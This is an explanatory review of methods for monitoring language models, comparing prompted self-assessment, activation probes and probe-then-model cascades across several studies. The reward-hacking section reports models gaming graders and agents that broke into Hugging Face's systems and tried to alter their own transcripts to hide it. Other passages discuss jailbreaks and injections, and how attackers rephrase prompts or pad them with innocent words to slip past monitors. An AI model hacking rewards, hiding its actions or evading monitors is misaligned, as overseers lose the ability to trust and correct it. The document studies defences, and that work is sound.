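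Text monitors fine-tuned on fixed categories did not adapt as well. Llama Guard 4, a successor to *Llama Guard*, had an AUROC of 0.913 on decomposition attacks and 0.803 on injections. When Pramod and colleagues replaced its built-in categories with their own list of policies, its AUROC rose to 0.928 on decomposition attacks and barely changed, at 0.802, on injections. Neither list had a category for an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave, so we can't tell from these results whether adding one would have helped.

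The prompts also flag many transcripts in which the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues took 548 decomposition transcripts and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. On nine of the ten models tested, the intent prompt flagged between 82% and 99% of these transcripts, and it usually gave the refusal itself a score above 8. The action prompt almost always scored the refusal as harmless, but on most models it still flagged between about 30% and 50% of the transcripts because of earlier steps. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the developer wants to catch. A person who keeps requesting malware may deserve attention even if the model always refuses. Anthropic's assessment lets the developer decide whether to flag such cases because it records the harmful request and the refusal separately.

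### What a detailed rubric adds

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested how much a rubric, or list of specific criteria, helps a model judge whether responses are safe. For each prompt in their benchmark, a model wrote a separate rubric with an average of 4.5 possible harms, each with its own exemptions. One prompt asks for a charming explanation of how to make cream-gas canisters and what inhaling the gas feels like. With the rubric, the judge passed a response that described the sensation but put nerve damage first, and failed one that described pleasurable sensations with too little warning.

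The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 236 responses. The judge agreed with the humans on 87.29% of them when given a generic safety prompt, and on 86.86%, one response fewer, when given a detailed definition of the relevant category. With a rubric specific to each prompt, agreement rose to 95.34%, or 19 more responses than with the generic prompt. The gain therefore came from criteria suited to the case, not from a longer prompt. The sample is small, and the benchmark consists of prompts written to elicit harm, so the result may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

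The rubrics are also long, averaging 4,060 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token conversation in the cache, adding a rubric to the 80-token question raises the monitoring computation from 4% to about 54% of the computation needed to serve the conversation. A live monitor would also have to write the rubric, which roughly doubles the 54%. The benchmark could reuse each rubric for 11 models' responses to the same prompt, but a rubric for a live conversation might be useful only once. A safety monitor could shorten each rubric by leaving out the eight items that judge usefulness.

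A model may generate far more text when writing a rubric than the rubric itself contains. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a safety checker for agents that operate computers, in which a model writes the rubric in a separate request before it investigates. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of 1,642 reasoning tokens per task for this request, and Qwen3.5-9B used 9,872. When a single prompt covered both the rubric and the investigation, they used 204 and 269. *SCOUT* argues that the longer reasoning can bring out subtle concerns, but token counts alone don't show that it improves the verdicts.

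Checking each criterion separately costs still more, but the cost rises less than the number of requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Luna cost $1.84 when it judged one criterion per request and $1.01 when it judged whole rubrics. Without the prompt cache, the costs would have been $3.45 and $1.46.

### Reasoning before the answer

A developer can also ask the model to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Pramod and colleagues compared four types of prompt with and without this request. The table shows the results for the basic zero-shot prompt on decomposition attacks.

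| Model | Output tokens per transcript, without and with reasoning | AUROC, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 241 and 16,727 | 0.945 and 0.958 |
| Qwen3.6 | 235 and 23,573 | 0.966 and 0.962 |

With the other prompts, reasoning also raised Gemma's AUROC, by 0.013 to 0.036, and lowered Qwen's, by 0.004 to 0.024. Reasoning also did not make up for a poorly chosen question. On injections, it raised Gemma's AUROC with the basic prompt from 0.511 to 0.585, while asking about the agent's action raised it to 0.852.

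*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning in small fine-tuned monitors. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 score was 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. A 395-million-parameter classifier that gives only a verdict scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a larger monitor that reasons first.

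The reasoning may have so little effect because the model's verdict is effectively fixed before it writes the reasoning. When Na had a monitor reason repeatedly about each input, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 2.5% of verdicts on text changed.

These last two experiments tested monitors fine-tuned to reason in a set way, not frontier models that can reason at length. Na also suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning. Pramod and colleagues' results are closer to the case of a developer who prompts a general model, and they suggest improving the question before paying for longer answers.

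### Conditions for relying on the answer

Anthropic uses self-assessment to review conversations afterwards, not to block them. Ifeng reports that using it to block in real time would reduce attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which message caused the block and can rephrase it. Background monitoring doesn't show the attacker which messages were flagged. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and refers accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

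This arrangement can tolerate individual mistakes. If each harmful conversation had an independent 78% chance of being flagged, an account with five of them would receive at least two flags 99% of the time. An account with 20 harmless conversations, at a false-positive rate of 1%, would receive at least one flag 18% of the time but two or more only 1.7% of the time. But real errors are not independent. A security tester whose legitimate work resembles an attack might trigger a false alarm in every conversation. Anthropic handles such cases by adding to the instruction an allow-list that names the system the tester may examine. Claude still flags attacks on anything else.

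Asking is less dependable when the monitor has to stop an agent at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the action prompt on Gemma first flagged 43% of decomposition attacks in this window, although it could flag 94% of them at some point. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often while the agent was still preparing, for example by drafting a phishing message. Early flags may be acceptable if a person reviews them, but a system that automatically stops the agent would interrupt a lot of work before any harm had occurred.

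The case for asking the model is strongest when a developer serves a capable model, can reuse its cache and has people to review flags within hours or days. The developer needs a written definition of the harm and enough labelled conversations to test the prompt and set a threshold, but not enough to train a classifier. The model must also have no reason to hide what the developer is looking for. Ifeng notes that a future model capable of deceiving people in its responses could also lie in its assessments.

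## The case for reading activations

A probe can check a conversation while it is still going on, whereas asking a model works best when people can review its flags hours later. A probe can also score every token with almost no extra computation, and a developer can run many probes at once. Supporters of probes also argue that activations can hold evidence of misconduct that a model leaves out of its written output. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

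### Checking every token as it appears

Suppose a model streams a 1,000-token reply, and harmful instructions begin at token 300. Asking the model about the reply at the end would be 700 tokens too late. Asking every 200 tokens could catch the problem at token 400, but would add about 40% to the computation for the reply. A probe's score could rise within a few tokens of the first instruction, allowing the software to stop the reply. If the model is acting as an agent, the software could stop a command before it runs.

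Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens reduces this risk, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes training probes with this kind of smoothing. Averaging delays detection slightly, because several suspicious tokens must appear before the average rises. The developer should also test the probe on unfinished text, because a probe trained only on complete conversations might flag the start of a reply that describes an attack, even though the reply may go on to explain how to prevent it.

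The activations may require no extra computation, but someone still has to write the software that reads them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, sells tools based on that research. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes having to modify the server running a trillion-parameter model to collect the model's activations. Most of this engineering work is done once, so it matters less to a large provider than to a small one.

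### A probe for high-stakes conversations

Continuous checking is useful only if the probe is accurate enough. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues tested the accuracy of a probe for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice. These conversations are often harmless, but a mistake or lie by the model would matter more in them.

They trained the probe entirely on synthetic data. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone might send in each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. This produced about 8,000 examples in English, French, German and Hindi.

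The main danger with such data is that the probe learns to recognize particular words rather than high stakes. In early versions, high-stakes messages relied too heavily on certain words, so McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier that only counted words, then removed the examples that contained the most revealing ones. The classifier labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so words such as "crisis" and "minor" were strong clues. But a similar word-based classifier did much worse than the probe on the test data, which suggests that the probe had learned more than a list of words.

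The six test sets were very different from the training data, whose messages averaged about 99 tokens.

| Test set | Contents | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 |
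| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

GPT-4o also labelled the test data by rating the stakes from 1 to 10. Human reviewers agreed with its high or low label 86.7% of the time, and with each other only 77.6% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues left out examples rated from 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o was unsure. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real traffic, which includes many borderline cases.

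### How the probe compared with prompted models

The probe used attention pooling to combine the activations of all tokens at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data and averaged 0.916 on the six external test sets. The table compares the probe with prompted models.

| Monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompted Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 |
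| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, with reasoning | 0.960 |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.970 |

The paper's figures for the prompted models don't fully agree. A separate comparison of model sizes gives 0.877 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B. With either set of figures, the probe did at least as well as the prompted 8-billion-parameter model but worse than the 70-billion-parameter one.

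A Llama-3.1-8B monitor fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probe did better than the probe, while a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B monitor did worse. The larger model is unlikely to be less suited to the task, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found good training settings for it. So the probe's win over Gemma is weaker evidence than its loss to Llama.

The probe's great advantage is that it needs roughly a millionth of the computation that an 8-billion-parameter monitor does. The researchers assumed that every prompted monitor must reprocess the whole conversation, including Llama-3.3-70B when it checks its own conversations. They note that asking the model at the end of the original chat could take less computation, but they didn't test how this would affect accuracy. The factor of a million therefore doesn't apply to a self-monitor that reuses the KV cache.

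The probe did worse when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught about 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither monitor should act alone when a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probe as a first filter that could operate at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% if a flag only leads to another automatic check.

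All these models are now old, and newer ones may have changed the comparison. Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B raised the probe's AUROC from 0.887 to 0.916 and the prompted model's from 0.877 to 0.929. If this pattern continued, stronger models would improve both methods but widen the prompted model's lead, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Where the probe failed

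McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find the probe's weaknesses. The probe scored a prompt about a person leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but scored it as low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The probe could also score high-stakes prompts as low-stakes. This could happen when a prompt advocated "responsible money laundering", or when a harmful request followed a harmless one, such as a request for a three-day plan for Barcelona that ended by asking for instructions for harassing people in the street.

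An attention probe can miss a dangerous request even when it gives the dangerous words high scores, because its attention weights may favour other words. In one example, the word "jammer" got a high score, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", so the total score was low. An attacker could exploit this by adding respectable-sounding words. A developer who asks a model instead can at least tell it to ignore claims about good intentions, though asking doesn't automatically solve the problem.

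Some of the probe's errors came from missing context. In ToolACE, an agent might provide share prices to a financial company whose customers trade on them. Quoting a price is routine in most conversations but high-stakes in this one, and the probe often missed such cases. On Mental Health, it made the opposite error on short messages, giving high scores to remarks such as "What's the schedule?" It did worse on these posts than nearly all the other monitors, and the researchers don't know why.

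A small amount of data from the application can correct many of these errors. In their summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. This put the probe ahead of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison covers only the four test sets that had extra examples for training. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the larger monitors on those examples, so the result doesn't show that probes benefit more from such data.

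Labels can be a good way to convey a distinction that is hard to write down. A team might agree on which of 256 conversations deserve attention without being able to state their rule. When the rule is easy to state, as with the share prices, adding a sentence to a prompt is simpler.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with language models in a cascade. The probe scored every conversation, and a larger model checked only those with the least certain probe scores. To select these, the researchers ranked the conversations by probe score and took a chosen percentage from the middle. With 40%, for example, the larger model received everything between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The final score for these conversations was the average of the two monitors' scores, and the rest kept their probe scores.

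A cascade in which the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B checked 40% of the conversations performed as well as that model checking all of them. More generally, adding the probe gave the same AUROC with between a third and a half of the computation. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B was still the most accurate monitor, and cascades used less computation to approach its performance but did not match it.

Combining the probe with a second monitor could also improve accuracy, even when the second monitor was weaker. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did worse than the probe, but the two together did better than either alone. This can happen when monitors make different mistakes. If the probe gives the food-delivery message a score of 0.7 because of the word "emergency" and the second monitor gives it 0.1, the average is 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. The second monitor still has to be reasonably good. Adding prompted Gemma-3-1B,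 which had an AUROC of 0.713, made the results much worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also found that combining linear probes with external classifiers improved performance, so the benefit isn't limited to the high-stakes task.

McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their selection rule for use in practice. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was a sensible place to look for doubtful cases. In a service where only one conversation in 100 is high-stakes, the conversation in the middle is almost certainly low-stakes, and most of the high-stakes ones are near the top. A developer would therefore normally send the highest-scoring conversations to the larger model.

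### Many concepts at once

A single probe detects only what its labels describe, but a developer can run many at once. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running more than 50 on every conversation, for concepts such as deception, pressure and inconsistency. A conversation that is both high-stakes and deceptive would then deserve more attention than a deceptive one about something trivial.

SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes a system called GAVEL that builds on this idea. Its developers train detectors for small "cognitive elements", such as "create content" and "personal information", and combine them in logical rules. A rule for phishing, for example, could require several elements to be active together. The developers want to publish the elements and rules for others to reuse, as security teams already do with Snort rules for network attacks and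 YARA rules for malware. If the necessary elements already existed, someone could write a rule for a new threat without training another probe, which would give probes some of the flexibility of a written prompt.

Running many probes makes false alarms harder to control. If 50 probes each had a false-positive rate of 1% and made independent errors, at least one would flag about 39% of harmless conversations. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each probe would need a rate of about 0.02%. Rules that require several elements to be present reduce false alarms. Two independent probes that each fire on 5% of harmless conversations would both fire on only 0.25%. But real probes are rarely independent. A phishing rule that required only creating content and using personal information would also flag a polite letter to a customer, so it needs a more specific element.

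SC Media also reports that activation analysis works across languages and can detect malicious intent when a user rewords a prompt to avoid a filter. McKenzie and colleagues provide some support for the first claim. In their synthetic data, training probes on one language and testing them on another had no significant effect on accuracy. Their "responsible money laundering" example casts doubt on the second, at least for a single probe.

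A larger set of probes still can't cover a harm nobody has thought of. McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers have to choose the concepts in advance and prepare training data for each, and that any concept they omit leaves a blind spot.

### Reward hacking that the written reasoning doesn't show

Besides cost, another argument for probes is that they can detect things a monitor can't find in the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes this argument about reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score on a task through a shortcut that its developers didn't want. The model might find the answer key, exploit a bug or manipulate the program that grades it.

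Goodfire studied three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. This included copying a remembered solution word for word after being told to solve the problem independently, as well as recognising that the task was a test and reasoning about hidden checks.

Developers often look for such behaviour by having a second language model read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Goodfire sees two problems with this. First, checking large volumes of text is expensive. Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each had 20,000 tokens, checking them all once with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $19 million, or $0.04 per transcript. Second, the text may be incomplete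 or misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire, models involved in the incident tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

Goodfire found its internal signal with a method called difference in means, which is simpler than fitting a probe by logistic regression. The researchers took simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted the average activations for honest examples from the average for examples with a hack. If the average is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for examples with a hack and (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) for honest ones, the difference is (1.5, 0, −0.5), which is a direction in the space of activations. These numbers serve as the weights of a linear probe, so a token with activations (1, 3, 0) scores 1.5. The second activation has no effect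 on the score because its average was the same in both groups.

This method picks up anything that differs between the groups, even if it is unrelated to cheating. For instance, if the hacking examples contained more error messages, the direction would partly detect error messages. As a check, Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the highest-scoring passages. One was about manufacturers that design computers to be fast in speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither passage looks like the synthetic code, so the direction seems to capture a general idea of gaming a measure.

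Both passages describe cheating without being examples of it, which points to a possible source of false alarms. A model that reads an article about reward hacking, or considers a shortcut and rejects it, might produce a similar signal. The evidence supports the claim that activations related to cheating accompany reward hacking, which is more limited than Goodfire's claim that models "know" when they are doing it. A developer would have to test the probe on harmless conversations about cheating before trusting its flags.

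Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. This claim matters most for the comparison with asking, because it would mean that a probe can add information as well as save money. It also depends heavily on the labels. Whoever writes a synthetic example decides whether it contains a hack, but someone has to judge a real attempt afterwards. When only the probe flags an attempt, it may have found a hack that the text monitor missed or raised a false alarm. A researcher can check for a copied solution by comparing it with the published one. Reasoning about hidden tests is much harder to judge, since a model can think about the tests and still write an honest solution.

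The high rate of hacking also makes a monitor's accuracy hard to judge. If 96% of attempts involve a hack, a monitor that flags everything is right 96% of the time. A sample of 500 attempts would include only 20 honest ones, so each false alarm would raise the false-positive rate by five percentage points. A convincing test needs many more honest attempts, preferably on equally difficult tasks.

The probes could be useful during training despite some false alarms. Goodfire suggests pausing an attempt when a probe flags it, or using the flags to find tasks that encourage cheating because they are broken or impossible. A person can check a flagged task once and repair it for all later attempts. Using the probe's score directly as a training penalty would be riskier, because the model might learn to cheat without triggering the probe.

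### What Goodfire's commercial monitors cost

Goodfire sells monitors based on activations. It had earlier trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to find personal data in text for the Japanese company Rakuten. According to the company's own figures from October 2026, its monitors cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for an external monitor, and caught 93% of malicious sessions.

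The claimed saving, a factor of about 1,100, depends on which external monitor Goodfire chose for the comparison. That monitor costs $200,000 per million checks, or $0.20 per check, slightly more than the $0.161 Claude Fable 5.2 would cost to read a 20,000-token conversation without a cache. A cheaper external check would reduce the saving considerably, as the following figures for a conversation of that length show.

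| External check | Cost per million | Compared with $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, no cache | $161,000 | 870 times |
| Sonnet 5.5, no cache | $40,000 | 216 times |
| Fable 5.2, conversation in the cache | $5,000 | 27 times |

The table illustrates how much the choice of monitor matters. It doesn't correct Goodfire's figure, because the company's exchanges may be shorter or longer than this. The probe is much cheaper in every row, but a developer who can already ask a question on cached text would save only about half a cent per conversation by using a probe. That may not justify collecting labels and modifying the server.

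The 93% is a per-session rate, and a session can contain many exchanges. A monitor with an independent 40% chance of catching each malicious exchange would catch at least one of five about 92% of the time. False alarms accumulate over a session in the same way, so a buyer needs the false-positive rate per session before comparing the 93% with another monitor's results.

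## The case for using a probe first and a prompted model second

A developer can also combine the two monitors in a cascade, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The probe scores every conversation, and a larger model checks only the doubtful ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since tested cascades for detecting misuse of their commercial models.

### The rule and its cost

The rule needs two thresholds. The system clears a conversation if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the system uses the model's answer. With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a conversation that scores −3.1 passes, one that scores 4.2 is flagged, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the model.

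Suppose the probe costs c_probe per conversation, asking the model costs c_ask, and the software defers a share d of conversations to the model. The expected cost per conversation is

c_probe + d × c_ask.

In the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 2,000-token conversation, the probe takes about 20 million operations and a fresh pass with the question takes 133 trillion. If the software defers 8% of conversations to the prompted model, the average is 0.08 × 133 trillion, or 10.6 trillion operations per conversation. The probe adds too little to change this figure. The table gives the computation used for monitoring as a share of the computation used to serve the conversation.

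| Second stage | Asking about every conversation | Asking about 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh pass | 104% | 8.3% |
| Separate 4-billion-parameter text monitor | 13% | 1.1% |
| Same model, question added to the KV cache | 4% | 0.3% |

The cascade divides the cost by 12.5 in every row, but the absolute saving is far larger in the first row than in the last. A developer who can reuse the cache saves little by adding a cascade, especially on long conversations. The cascade saves the most when the second stage is a fresh pass, a large separate model or a model that reasons at length before answering. It also shortens the average wait, since only the deferred conversations go through the second stage.

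Some cascades have no upper threshold and send every high-scoring conversation to the prompted model. The probe can then clear a conversation but can't block one by itself. When harmful conversations are rare, this adds few queries to the prompted model.

### How a weaker monitor can improve a stronger one

A cascade can be more accurate than the better of its two stages. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are harmful. A model that checks all of them misses 5 harmful ones and falsely flags 20 harmless ones, making 25 mistakes. Now suppose a probe first clears 900 conversations, only one of which is harmful. If the model would have caught that one but falsely flagged 12 of the other 899, the cascade misses 6 and falsely flags 8. It makes 14 mistakes, and the model checks only 100 conversations.

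In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that a two-stage system often did slightly better than its stronger stage alone, even though they didn't combine the scores. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage removes many more of the stronger stage's false alarms than of its correct flags.

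*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a cascade in which both stages must flag a case. If their errors are independent, the true-positive rates multiply, and so do the false-positive rates. A probe with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, followed by a model with rates of 90% and 2%, would catch 85.5% of harmful cases and flag 0.1% of harmless ones, so adding the model misses some harmful cases but removes nearly all of the probe's false alarms. However, prompted monitors built on models of the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and a second stage that always repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second stage that uses a different kind of evidence. A probe and a model's written answer provide somewhat different kinds of evidence, even when both come from the same weights.

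Deferring more cases doesn't always improve accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades in which the most accurate judge went first and its least confident verdicts were referred to another judge. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when the first judge deferred 20% to 30% of cases, and it eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, any deferral made the results worse. A developer therefore has to choose the deferral rate by testing.

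### Google DeepMind's test on cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues' January 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Flash is the fullest comparison of a probe, a prompted model and a cascade. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and both groups' questions resemble ordinary programming.

The researchers trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of the model, using only 3,175 prompts, none of them long. They then tested every monitor on nine sets of prompts that differed from the training data. Two sets contained ordinary requests. One had short coding prompts, and the other had coding requests surrounded by whole software repositories, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. Two more contained "hard negatives", harmless questions about security that look like attacks,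 such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The other five contained attacks:

- short requests
- requests hidden in long code
- conversations that became malicious over several turns
- requests altered with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards
- requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three prompted Gemini models. Prompted Flash is a self-monitor here, because the probes check inputs to Flash. The detection instructions come before the user's text, so each check needs a new pass through the text.

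To rank the monitors, the researchers combined the nine error rates into one weighted average. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. False alarms on ordinary prompts have the highest weight because attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a low false-positive rate would affect many innocent users. For each probe, the researchers picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. The prompted models answered yes or no.

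| Test set | Flash | Pro | Selected probe | Flash-Lite | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Hard negatives, short | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 14.8% | 8.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
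| Short | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| Long | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Several turns | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 70.5% |
| Rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 47.6% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 3.71% | 6.18% |

The selected probe's weighted error is close to that of Flash and Pro and lower than Flash-Lite's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a prompted model. But the results differ widely between test sets. The probe was better than Flash at catching known jailbreaks and attacks in long code, while Flash missed only half as many attacks rewritten as stories as the probe did. A cascade that uses both can exploit these differences.

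The weighted figures should be read with some caution. Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. These differ from the published figures, so Kramár and colleagues must have combined the sets somewhat differently. The five monitors rank in the same order either way, but the ranking does depend on the weights. In an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The probe achieved this with a stricter threshold, which also made it miss 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Some of the sets are also small. Every published rate for the multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set had only 61 conversations.

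### Repairing the probe for long prompts

The mean linear probe missed 99% of attacks in long code because a short request barely changed the average score. Kramár and colleagues found that a standard attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the ordinary long prompts, though they describe its problem with long inputs as false alarms.

Taking a maximum solves this problem but can cause false positives. One linear probe used the highest value of a running average, weighted toward recent tokens, as its score. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives.

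In the selected probe, a small neural network first transforms each token's activations. The probe then computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. A harmful request can therefore dominate the average for its own run however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

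Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and found designs that also keep maximum scores. The best one had a weighted error of 2.53%, and the difference from the selected probe's error could easily be due to chance.

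A developer could instead train an ordinary attention probe on long prompts. That worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. A developer who trains one probe might accept the extra cost, since it arises only in training, but it matters more to a team that trains hundreds of versions. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main designs 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

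### Sending the probe's doubtful cases to Flash

The cascade used the probe's decision when its score was very low or very high, and prompted Flash decided the rest. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues started with Flash deciding every case, then replaced it with the probe step by step from both ends of the probe's ranking. The probe cleared the lowest-scoring cases and flagged the highest-scoring ones. At each step, they chose the end where replacing Flash added less error per query saved. Some steps reduced the error because the probe was right where Flash was wrong. This procedure gives the lowest error for each number of Flash queries.

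The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning.

Kramár and colleagues say that a cascade that beats Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. By the formula above, deferring 8% of cases should cost about a twelfth as much. The lower figure may come from a setting that defers fewer cases and still beats Flash, or the deferred prompts may have been much shorter than average. An appendix gives the best deferral rate as about 3%. This is a large saving either way, but a developer should plan for a saving of between 12-fold and 50-fold.

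There is good evidence that a cascade can match prompted Flash at a small fraction of its cost, but weaker evidence that it makes fewer mistakes. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, and the researchers chose the best setting from the test results, which tends to make it look more accurate than it is.

The comparison also leaves out the cheapest form of asking, which is to add a question at the end of the cached conversation. A fiftieth of a fresh pass is about 2% of the cost of serving the conversation. Asking Flash about every case from the cache might have cost about as much, or less for very long prompts. The study doesn't show whether the answers would have been as accurate.

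### Anthropic's experiments with reused computation

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues asked how much of a classifier's work the monitored model already does. They trained detectors to flag requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They then tested the detectors on disguised questions and on attacks that people had written against other classifiers.

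One method was to copy the end of the monitored model and retrain only its last layer as a classifier. The copy takes the original model's activations as input, so it adds only about one layer of computation. It performed about as well as a separate fine-tuned classifier that uses a quarter as much computation as the monitored model. A linear probe whose score was the highest value of a running average performed about as well as, or slightly better than, a classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the monitored model. A probe that averaged all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, as it later did on Gemini.

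The researchers then ran each detector as a first step before their best and most expensive classifier, a fine-tuned version of the largest model. Anything the detector scored below a single threshold was treated as harmless, and everything else went to the large classifier. With the retrained layer or the running-average probe as the first step, the system cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone and did about as well.

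The better first stage depends on the compute budget. In Cunningham and colleagues' illustrative figures, the retrained layer uses 4.25% as much compute as the large classifier, and the probe uses 0.1%. If 5% of harmless prompts go on to the large classifier, the totals are 9.25% and 5.1%. With a total budget of 5%, the retrained layer leaves 0.75% for the second stage, while the probe leaves 4.9%. They found that the probe was the best first stage at that budget and that the retrained layer generally did better at larger budgets.

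### From the first Constitutional Classifiers to a probe-led cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are text monitors trained on examples that a model writes from a "constitution", a list of what users may and may not ask for. The first version checked prompts and responses separately. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

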